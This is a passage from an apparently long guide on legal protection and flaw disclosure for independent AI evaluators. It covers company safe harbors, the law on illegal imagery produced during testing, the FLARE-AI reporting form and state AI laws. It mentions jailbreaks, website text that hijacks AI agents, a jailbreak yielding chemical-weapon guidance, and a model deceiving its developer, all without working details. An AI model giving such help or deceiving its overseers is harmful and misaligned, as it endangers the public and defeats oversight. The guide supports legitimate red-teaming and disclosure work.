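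Anthropic keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, though it will generally presume she did if she follows the rules. Some of those rules are poorly suited to evaluation. She must test only to find vulnerabilities and report them to Anthropic, and she may not disclose a vulnerability until the company gives written permission. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to respond.

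Anthropic previously ran a separate disclosure program (Anthropic, 2026), which HackerOne's records mark as having the Gold Standard. The program's text gave Anthropic the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, contrary to HackerOne's advice, so a badge does not guarantee that a company follows that advice. Anthropic closed the program in May 2026 and moved new reports to the bug bounty. The bounty's record that month was blank for both of HackerOne's safe harbors. This may be an administrative detail, but it is not evidence that Anthropic has adopted the AI text.

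### OpenAI

OpenAI's position is less clear. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought its scope was still ambiguous. One problem is that the word "academic" might exclude a freelancer who uses the same methods as a professor.

OpenAI's later documents do not make clear whether its 2024 wording covers evaluators. On its disclosure page, OpenAI encourages good-faith security research but makes no promise about lawsuits, and refers readers to its bug bounty rules. Its policy for assigning public catalog numbers to security flaws excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). Its usage policy bans unsolicited safety testing, which adds to the doubt. An evaluator who wants to rely on the 2024 wording should ask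 OpenAI in writing whether it covers her.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that are not ordinary security flaws, such as website text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks and replies that merely break OpenAI's content rules. The company may still accept other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take a specific step to fix them. A chatbot's repeated failure to offer a crisis line to a suicidal teenager might qualify, but a general tendency to suggest lower salaries to women probably would not, because no single change would fix it.

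The program also invites reports on ways to evade account bans. Inviting such reports is not the same as permitting an evaluator whom OpenAI has suspended to evade her ban and continue an unrelated study.

### Google and Meta

In March 2024, Google and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as work on unauthorized access to accounts, according to the summary of the proposal that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Meta, like Anthropic, reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta could withdraw a researcher's right to use Llama 2, a model that anyone could download. Google and Meta may have changed their wording since then.

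### Why exclude harmful replies?

Companies have a fair reason not to pay for every report of a bad reply. Jailbreaks are easy to find and often hard to fix permanently, so a bounty could attract thousands of near-identical reports. Weak reports have already overwhelmed some programs. According to Pwnkit, the software project curl announced in late 2025 that it would close its bounty program because it was receiving so many poor AI-written submissions.

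A company can promise not to sue people who test its chatbot without also promising to pay them or answer every email, so the burden of paying and replying is not a good reason to refuse legal protection. Separating the two promises would add little to the company's work or expenses, and would help evaluators more than a small chance of a reward.

### Could bad actors claim cover?

Critics worry that a criminal caught jailbreaking a model could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what the person did, which others could examine afterwards, and not on a license granted in advance. A scammer who never reported a flaw, or who used the output to cheat people, would fail the conditions and remain open to legal action. A document in the files of the Senate Commerce Committee similarly argues that criminals do not wait for programs for disclosing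 security flaws to start and gain nothing from joining them.

This reply works well for lawsuits. A company always makes the decision to sue after the testing has happened, when it can examine the prompts, the reports and what the person published. A safe harbor only sets out what the company should look for. An honest evaluator can prepare by writing a dated study plan before starting.

The reply is weaker for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block someone while the prompts are arriving, when a researcher's prompts look much like anyone else's. Judging conduct later also does not help if the output itself is dangerous. If someone posing as a researcher obtains working instructions for a poison, they will still have them after the company closes the account a week later.

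Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor. They suggest that trusted outside bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Advance approval seems reasonable for tests involving dangerous biology, but a quick appeal would be enough for tests in which a researcher poses as a teenager and sends ordinary messages.

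Who judges the researcher's conduct also matters. If the company has sole discretion, it judges research whose findings may embarrass it. A court is independent but expensive. AI evaluation has fewer settled customs than security research. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release their prompts. An honest evaluator could therefore struggle to show that she had followed accepted practice.

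### Can a company withdraw the promise?

A safe harbor is voluntary, so a company can withdraw it for future research, though it is less free to withdraw it for research already done. HackerOne describes a safe harbor as "a binding commitment", and a court might well hold a company to a published promise that a researcher relied on.

Anthropic can change its policy at any time, but flaws that researchers have already disclosed remain covered by the old version. A researcher who has run tests but not yet reported the results does not have that assurance. She can reduce the risk by saving a dated copy of the policy and reporting serious findings as she makes them.

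Both HackerOne texts apply only while a program is active. Pwnkit found that 135 of its 590 programs had paused submissions, and it is unclear whether a paused program counts as active. Once a company has switched on the AI text, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. This makes a sudden withdrawal less likely, but the company can still ask for one, and only a law could give researchers protection that the company cannot cancel.

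### The example study

The table gives a rough estimate of what each policy would cover if the companion chatbot's maker had adopted it.

| Policy | Part A: 500 prompts | Part B: 200 participants | Part C: donated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | Yes, including her account | Partly | Hardly relevant |
| HackerOne's AI text | Probably, but not her account | Partly | Hardly relevant |
| HackerOne's Gold Standard | Probably not | No | No |
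| Anthropic's policy | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's policies | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
| Google's and Meta's policies, 2024 | Probably not | No | No |

The hypothetical researcher should first check whether the company has a policy. Piao and colleagues found that companies that build AI applications, rather than the underlying models, often had disclosure policies that did not mention AI.

HackerOne's AI text would suit Part A well because the researcher is looking for unintended outcomes and her scripted messages harm nobody. She could also use the exemption from the company's terms to defend giving a false age. She would have to report her findings to the company. If the chatbot runs on another developer's model, she would also need to check that developer's policy. The Gold Standard would help only if she happened to find a security flaw.

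In Part B, the AI text could protect her from claims by the company but not from claims by her participants. Her research must also be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals". The company might object that she deliberately exposed lonely people to a chatbot she suspected was bad for them. Approval from an ethics board and her written rules for stopping a session would be good evidence that she designed the study carefully. It is unclear whether the text would also protect the participants.

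Safe harbors add almost no protection for Part C, because she does not access the company's systems and needs no authorization from it. The company also cannot waive a privacy claim by a donor's friend or relative.

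## What if a test produces illegal material?

No company can give an evaluator permission to commit a crime. This matters most for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to make or possess in the United States, the United Kingdom and many other countries, even to test whether an AI model can produce them. Independent evaluators should therefore never try to produce such images, and they need a plan in case one appears by accident.

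### Is it strict liability?

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues call these "strict liability" cases, because a person may break the law just by possessing the evidence or submitting it in a report. This is only partly accurate under US federal law. Prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly made, received or possessed the image. In a 1994 case about distribution, the Supreme Court held that the person must also know that the image shows a minor. But prosecutors do not have to prove a bad motive, and the law has no exemption for research.

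Suppose an evaluator is testing an image generator for racial stereotypes and it returns an abuse image. She has probably committed no crime at that moment, because she did not know the generator would produce it. If she recognizes the image and saves it for her report, she knowingly possesses it. Someone who set out to get the image can't claim ignorance, and may be at risk even if the model refuses, because federal law also punishes attempts.

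Federal law has a narrow defense for people who possess only one or two such images. They must promptly and in good faith either take reasonable steps to destroy the images or report them to law enforcement and give it access, without keeping the images or letting anyone else see them. The defense covers possessing the images but not making them.

### Does the child have to be real?

A sexual image of a child can be illegal in the United States even if the child does not exist. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. Congress then passed section 1466A, which covers computer-generated images and drawings only if they are obscene, as Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains. Obscene material is, roughly, sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious artistic, political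 or scientific value. Making or distributing such an image carries at least five years in prison.

| What the image shows | Position under US federal law |
|---|---|
| The abuse of a real child | Illegal |
| A real, identifiable child who falsely appears to take part in a sexual act | Illegal |
| An invented child, in an obscene image | Illegal to make or distribute; one court has rejected a charge of private possession |
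| An invented child, in an image that is not obscene | Probably protected speech |

In United States v. Anderegg, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using an image generator to make obscene pictures of invented children. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, relying on a 1969 ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material in a person's own home. The judge let the charges of making and distributing the images go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

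An evaluator should not count on the last row of the table. She cannot reliably tell whether a face belongs to a real child, since image generators learn from photographs of real people. A jury might also disagree with her about what is obscene. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies these laws, says that online platforms will report all such images, including those the Constitution protects (*New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, 2024). An evaluator could therefore lose her account and face a police investigation over an image that a court would later find lawful.

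### What evaluators do instead

Evaluators can study this risk without asking any system for an abuse image. One way is to measure proxies, meaning related evidence that is lawful to collect. For example, they can check whether a developer says it removed abuse images from its training data, whether it publishes its child safety rules, and how many confirmed abuse images hotlines have traced to its product. Proxies are weaker evidence than a direct test because a company with excellent written rules can still have a bad filter.

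Researchers can also design a study so that they never see the material. In 2023, a Stanford team led by David Thiel examined LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion images that developers had used to train image generators. The team mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, without viewing the images themselves. Child protection organizations confirmed more than 1,000 matches.

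Direct work with developers is better left to specialists. Thorn (2025), a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, advertises child safety testing for AI companies. One client describes three months of red teaming that found limitations in its model and gaps in its policies. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the Tech Coalition, an industry association, recommends keeping such tests realistic but legal and agreeing on reporting procedures. But Thorn is a second party when a developer hires it, so the public may never learn what it finds.

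If an illegal image appears, the evaluator should stop immediately and not repeat the prompt to check the result. She should not take a screenshot or send the image to anyone, including the company, a colleague or her ethics board. She can write down the time, the product and a short description of the image. In the United States, she can report it to the police or to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. She should ask the authority or a lawyer what to do about any copy left in her chat history or on her computer.

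Illegal material is an exception to the usual advice to keep every transcript. The exception also applies to ordinary flaw reports, since few reporting systems give guidance on this material. *FLARE-AI* has people state at the start whether a flaw involves child sexual abuse material and, if it does, sends them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

### The UK's plan for authorized testers

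British law covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse more broadly than American law. Creating, possessing or distributing them is illegal, according to the UK government's (2026) factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and the law does not generally require them to be obscene. Courts do require a deliberate act by someone who knows what the image is, or is likely to be, so the law firm CMS (2025) slightly overstates the rule when it describes making or possessing them as a crime "regardless of intent". A "legitimate reason" can be a defense to possessing an image but not to making one, and a tester who generates an image is making it.

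In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defense for testers it authorizes. According to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the threat of prosecution had stopped developers from testing whether their own models could produce such images. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that public safety organizations also faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

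The plan is now law, in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A minister may make regulations that give authorized people a defense when they test whether a technology can create illegal material, or investigate whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. The defense can cover text as well as images. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) mentions testing whether a model gives advice on grooming children.

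The act does not list who qualifies. The government has named AI developers and child protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The act's wording would let a minister authorize an individual, but the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* refers to organizations with "a legitimate need" to test, so a freelancer is unlikely to qualify.

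The regulations may set conditions for testers, make breaking them a crime punishable by a fine, and charge testers fees to recover the government's costs. The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorization. The government also promised to set up a group of experts to help design wellbeing support for the researchers and safeguards against leaks. Parliament must approve the regulations but does not vote on individual testers.

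The power to make these regulations took effect on June 29, 2026, but the government does not seem to have made any yet. Until it does, nobody can use the defense. The delay already affects specialists such as the IWF (2026), which reported in May that it had found images of known victims on chatbot pages. It could not test whether the chatbots themselves produced such images, because that was beyond its "current legal remit".

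The act also creates an offense of possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offense was not yet in force in August 2026. It is aimed at specially modified models, not ordinary chatbots. An evaluator who downloaded such a model to study it could argue in her defense that she was trying to prevent crime, but she would have to prove it.

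### Is there anything similar in the United States?

Arkansas and some other states have exempted adversarial testing from their laws on possessing child sexual abuse images. This gives testers little security because stricter federal laws still apply, as Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out.

No US federal law has the same aim as the UK's, and there seems to be no prominent bill from 2025 or 2026 that would protect testers. In October 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a related bill to help remove abuse images from AI training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Removing these images would help, but a model may still be able to create abuse images without having been trained on any.

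The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill on chatbots, defines a "child safety policy" as a public document describing how a chatbot's provider reduces risks to children. Outside evaluators could lawfully check such documents, but the documents would not let them test the model directly.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor for this testing. She told Tech Policy Press that red teamers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders face no such limits. She also worked on a Stanford study that found legal risk was hindering tests by mainstream AI companies (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The study drew on 52 interviews, but only some could have been about red teaming, because they also covered schools, police, legislators and victims (Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse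 Material*).

The debate became more urgent in December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok generated and shared a sexualized image of two girls who looked about 12 to 16, as Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* recounts. Pfefferkorn then wrote a *New York Times* essay calling for immediate hearings. According to Newser, she compared AI testers to security researchers, whom the Justice Department did not protect until 2022, after major hacks.

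Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post about Pfefferkorn's essay, supports the change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. That is a fair reason not to expect too much from a safe harbor, which would permit companies to test but not make them do it. Her proposal, at least as these outlets report it, is also about AI companies, and a law limited to them would not change the legal position of independent evaluators.

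### Who should be allowed to test?

There is a strong case for letting a few people test directly. Offenders can experiment with a model as often as they like, while the people trying to stop them cannot lawfully check whether a safeguard works. The problem is also growing quickly. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before (*AI-generated child sexual abuse*, 2026).

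The most obvious worry is that offenders would pose as testers. Authorizing people by name deals with this much better than a general defense of good faith. Police could check whether a suspect was on the list of authorized testers, whereas under a general defense anyone caught with abuse images could claim to be a researcher. Authorization does less to prevent leaks, because even an honest tester might store images carelessly, so strict rules on storage and deletion are reasonable.

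These rules would shut out most small evaluators, who could struggle to pay for secure equipment, psychological support and government fees. Excluding them is easier to defend here than in most AI testing because a careless test for abuse images could create new ones that resemble a real child, whereas a parents' group that sends a chatbot messages about loneliness creates nothing dangerous.

A more serious problem is that the authorized testers may not be very independent. Developers would be testing their own models, and the IWF gets much of its money from technology companies. The minister who chooses the testers also sets their conditions, and those conditions could limit what they publish. The UK could reduce this problem by requiring testers to publish whether each product passed, and by letting outsiders nominate products for testing. A small evaluator could then raise a concern without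 handling illegal material.

The IWF argues that allowing tests "is not the same as requiring them", and wants the law to require developers to test their systems for this risk before release.

### Sexual images of adults

Other material can also be illegal to create. In England and Wales it is a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. An evaluator who uploads a colleague's photograph to test whether an app will produce a fake nude could therefore break the law, even if the evaluator deletes the result immediately. The UK's planned testing defense can cover these offenses and some involving extreme pornography.

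The US federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish, or threaten to publish, fake intimate images of adults without their consent, but not people who only create them. Some state laws go further, so an evaluator should check the law where she lives.

### The example study

The researcher should run Part A in text only, because some companion chatbots can send pictures. The IWF has found some companion chatbots modeled as children that encouraged users to act out abuse. Because she is posing as a 15-year-old, she should turn off image features before starting, never ask for a picture, and end any conversation that becomes sexual. She can still report how often conversations became sexual, which would be an important finding. Federal child pornography law covers images rather than text, but obscenity law can cover text, so she should ask a lawyer before keeping a sexual transcript.

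The 200 participants in Part B are adults, but they should also use a text-only version. The researcher's instructions should tell them to stop if they see a sexual image of a child and to report it to her in words, without a screenshot.

In Part C, the program that runs on the donors' computers to remove names should also remove every picture and attachment. Otherwise a donor could send the researcher an illegal image without either of them realizing it until she opened the file.

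## Where should an evaluator report a flaw?

An evaluator should usually report a flaw privately to the company that makes the system and give it a limited time to respond before publishing. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. It works well for bugs that a company can repair, but less well for much of what AI evaluators find. Many companies also have no proper channel for reports about harmful replies.

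### How coordinated disclosure works

The person who finds a flaw sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The company acknowledges the report, checks it and works on a fix, while the finder keeps the details secret so that criminals cannot use them. The finder then publishes the details on an agreed date, often 90 days after the report. Without a deadline, the company could put off the repair for as long as nobody else knew about the flaw.

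OpenAI's policy for security flaws follows most of these steps. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and credits finders who want credit. But it discusses a publication date only once it has a fix or "sufficient mitigation", so a finder whose report gets little attention could wait a long time for a date.

If a flaw affects several companies, or a company doesn't reply, the evaluator can go to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has taken reports, arranged fixes with the affected companies and published advisories, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both writers test AI models, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does some of its testing for developers.

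### Why AI flaws fit badly

An AI flaw can affect many products, because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models and many chatbots run on a model another company built. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised on the FLARE-AI reporting system, notes that people who find a flaw in one model do not usually check whether other companies' products share it (Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). If they report the flaw to only one company, other companies' products that share it remain vulnerable.

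AI flaws can also be hard to fix. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the bug is gone. But when a chatbot encourages self-harm in 3% of conversations, there is no such line to correct, and retraining may lower the rate without bringing it to zero. Bugcrowd, which ran the bug bounty OpenAI launched in 2023, said at the launch that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE (2023)). Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies exaggerate this problem for jailbreaks, because some defenses can block a whole class of them given a few examples. Such defenses help less when a chatbot gives bad advice in reply to an ordinary message.

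Reports about a model's replies also need different evidence. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), who proposed extending coordinated disclosure from security holes to AI flaws in general, argue that such reports must meet a standard of statistical validity. A screenshot shows that a bad reply is possible, but not how common it is. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

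Finally, many AI flaws are social harms, which security teams do not regard as their job. Piao, Woods and Li (2025) list companies' reasons for excluding certain AI flaws in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, another version of their study of 264 AI companies. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven described the behavior as expected, and five said that such flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That reason suits a team that protects users from one another, but it leaves out harm to the user in the session, such as a distressed teenager.

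### The FLARE-AI survey

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. AI developers run some of them, while others belong to security organizations such as CERT/CC or to public databases such as the AI Incident Database.

| Feature | Among the 12 systems |
|---|---:|
| Reporters can stay anonymous | 3 |
| There is a route to public disclosure | 9 |
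| The operator coordinates with other organizations | 8 |
| There is guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 |
| Fields on the form, required or optional | 7 to 53 |

The coordination figure probably overstates how much operators share reports, because it counts any operator that has a process for sharing them, even if it rarely uses that process. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The anonymity figure may now be too high, because Anthropic appears to have closed one of the three systems, its disclosure program on HackerOne, since the survey.

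The survey and the researchers' interviews revealed five problems:

- Researchers cannot find the right channel. Many did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had one.
- It is hard to tell what each system accepts, and organizations sort flaws into incompatible categories.
- Forms often omit what recipients need. A developer has to know the model's version and whether the person used an app, an API or another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name.
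- Recipients rarely pass reports on, so the finder has to contact every affected company. Doing this for a dozen organizations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.
- Few systems tell people what to do about material that is illegal to possess.

### How FLARE-AI sorts and sends a report

In response, the researchers built a free website, also called FLARE-AI. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the site does not accept.

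The first two answers classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. They also determine which questions come next, so someone reporting bad medical advice does not have to describe a hacker's methods. Only six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has 30.

At the end, the reporter can download the report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. The site preselects likely recipients based on her answers. It produces the report in a standard format that other organizations' software can read, and keeps no copy by default. If she sends the report to CERT/CC, its experts review it and may contact the affected companies, publish a note about the flaw and assign the flaw a public catalog number.

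The researchers refined the design with 49 experts at 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Finders generally wanted a short form while recipients wanted more detail, so the researchers made many fields optional. They made contact details optional too. They also renamed the "policy violations" field to "potential policy violations", because filling in the old field seemed like admitting wrongdoing. This matters to evaluators, who may well have broken a company's terms to find the flaw. Reporters now rate harm to individuals and to society separately, since subtle misinformation may do little damage to one person but a lot across millions.

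When the site launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws, saves recipients time or gets more flaws fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave the first two questions, and whether the site improves coordination, to future research. Their evidence so far comes mainly from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. These sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, which can help improve the form, but they cannot show that companies will act on the reports.

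The experts all came from organizations, mostly in North America and Europe, so the researchers may have missed problems that unaffiliated evaluators face. A better form also does not change what companies accept, so a developer that excludes harmful replies from its program can still ignore a well-organized report. If reporting becomes much easier, recipients may also get many near-identical reports, as some of the security researchers warned.

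### Keep quiet or warn people?

Companies often promise legal protection only to evaluators who report a flaw privately and stay silent about it for a period. Meanwhile, people keep using the product without knowing about the danger. How long an evaluator should wait before going public depends on whether the details would help someone cause harm, and whether users could protect themselves if they knew.

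| Finding | Report first to | If the company does not act | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug exposes other users' chats | The company's security program | CERT/CC | Details after the fix or on the agreed date |
| A jailbreak produces weapon instructions | The company's private safety channel | CERT/CC | A general description after the fix, without the prompts or replies |
| A chatbot gives teenagers harmful advice | The company's safety contact | A public database or the press | The failure rate within a few weeks, fixed or not |
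| A model suggests lower salaries to women | The company's safety contact | A public database or the press | Full results, after the company has had a chance to comment |

These are suggestions, not settled rules.

Evaluators who report a flaw through a bug bounty may lose the right to decide whether to publish it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A participant may therefore be unable to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

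TechTarget reported that OpenAI's 2023 bounty also barred researchers from publishing the flaws they submitted. It noted that these agreements let companies fix flaws without telling anyone.

The case for secrecy is strong while a dangerous jailbreak still works, because publishing it could help someone build a weapon. The case is much weaker after the fix, when secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful replies confidential, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies about the flaw.

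Anthropic set looser terms in its unpaid program for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that enable cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other companies about the flaw, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was so open because the US government had just forced the model offline.

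OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish flaws than it gives outsiders. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws it finds in other companies' software. OpenAI reports these privately first but does not commit to a strict timetable. It may publish without permission if the other company is unreachable or unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to people's safety. OpenAI's policy for flaws that outsiders report to it lists no such exceptions, but an outside evaluator could reasonably adopt them.

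Some reports get no real answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. An understaffed safety team would explain the silence just as well. Either way, an evaluator with a finding this dangerous should take it to a coordinator, not to social media.

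### Why rival developers rarely share reports

A developer that learns of a jailbreak could warn its competitors, but it has little commercial reason to help them or to admit a weakness. It may also worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sharing a jailbreak to get it fixed is probably legal in many cases, but even the perception that regulators might object can deter a cautious company, according to an article in Lawfare.

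Antitrust law has recently become less clear. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that in late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It also quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had stopped the forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's replies. This is good evidence that lawyers are limiting cooperation, though companies may prefer to blame the law rather than their own rivalry.

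The forum's members have agreed to share some safety information. The members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not SpaceXAI or any startup. The maker of a small companion chatbot would therefore not receive a warning through the forum, even if its product ran on a member's model.

In July 2026, two senators, one from each party, introduced a bill to reduce these fears. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about six severe risks in good faith and for no other significant purpose. The risks include help with weapons or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it met these conditions. Companies could also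 agree to delay a model's release if they notified the Justice Department first.

The bill could help an evaluator who finds a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions, because the first company to hear of it could safely warn the rest. It would do little for most of the flaws that small evaluators find, since biased replies and bad advice to teenagers are not among the six risks it covers. It also would not require companies to share anything. The *Just Security* article supports the bill, but its authors' organization advised the bill's sponsors.

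### One finding from Part A

Suppose 50 of the researcher's 500 prompts hint at suicide, and in 14 of the 50 replies the chatbot urges the invented 15-year-old not to tell her parents. The researcher saves the transcripts and notes the date, the app's version and the type of account. The next day she sends the same 50 prompts in new conversations and gets 12 more such replies. She can now report a rate of 26 in 100, which is much harder to dismiss than one screenshot.

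Before contacting the company, she reads its disclosure policy and the terms of any bounty, because accepting a confidentiality agreement could prevent her from publishing. She then fills in the FLARE-AI form. Her report probably counts as a hazard, because the teenager is fictional, nobody has been harmed yet, and no attacker is involved. She downloads the report and emails it to the company's safety contact, with a copy to the developer of the underlying model if she knows who that is. She could stay anonymous, but then the company could not ask her questions, and she might find it harder to claim its legal protection later.

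She includes only 25 of the 50 prompts, and tells the company that she will publish in 14 days and include its response. Ninety days would be too long to wait, because parents could act on a warning immediately. If the company's safe harbor requires a longer silence, she should ask for permission to publish the failure rate early. If the company refuses, she has to choose between warning parents and keeping her protection. She has already finished Part A, so losing her account would hurt her less than before, but she could no longer check whether the company had fixed the problem.

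On day 12 the company writes that it has updated the chatbot. She sends all 50 prompts twice more.

For the 25 prompts she shared, 13 of 50 replies were bad before the update and none were afterward. For the 25 prompts she kept back, the number fell only from 13 of 50 to 10. The company seems to have fixed her examples but not the underlying problem.

She publishes both results on day 14, along with the company's response. If the company had never replied, she would have published on the same day and said so. She can safely release the 25 prompts she shared, because they are ordinary messages that any unhappy teenager might write. She keeps the other 25 private to test the next version. She also sends the report to AVID, a public database of AI flaws, so that other researchers can find it.

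## What protection have governments enacted or proposed?

No US law gives independent evaluators of AI systems a general safe harbor. Since 2025, four states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but these mostly protect developers' own employees. Most leading developers have signed a European Union code that forbids them to retaliate against certain outside evaluators. Belgium and a few other countries protect security researchers by statute, but those laws cover software flaws, not harmful chatbot replies.

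### Four state laws

The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The other three laws are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

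All four laws apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The laws cover catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that these state laws and the EU's AI Act govern. However, companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so in January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under California's law. A startup that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model would normally fall outside these rules.

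| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects people who report dangers | Employees | No | Employees | Employees |
| Lets the public report serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe harbor for outside evaluators | No | No | No | No |

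The Connecticut column covers only the act's section on frontier developers.

California's new protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed that coverage, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This part of the law therefore doesn't protect a contractor whom a developer pays to test a model. Illinois's general whistleblower law also excludes independent contractors, as Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* explains. New York's bill originally protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

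In three of the states, anyone can report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency. The agency must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Few of an evaluator's findings would count as critical, because most kinds of incident on the list require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, so a red teamer who tricked a model into such behavior would not have a reportable incident, even though the finding would be important.

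These three laws remove one small obstacle to outside testing. They require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model, but giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can share an unreleased model with a tester without publishing the report first.

New York also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities, when they do academic research on AI models, from the duties it places on developers. The exemption does not protect a professor who breaks a chatbot's terms of service.

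### Could these laws make testing harder?

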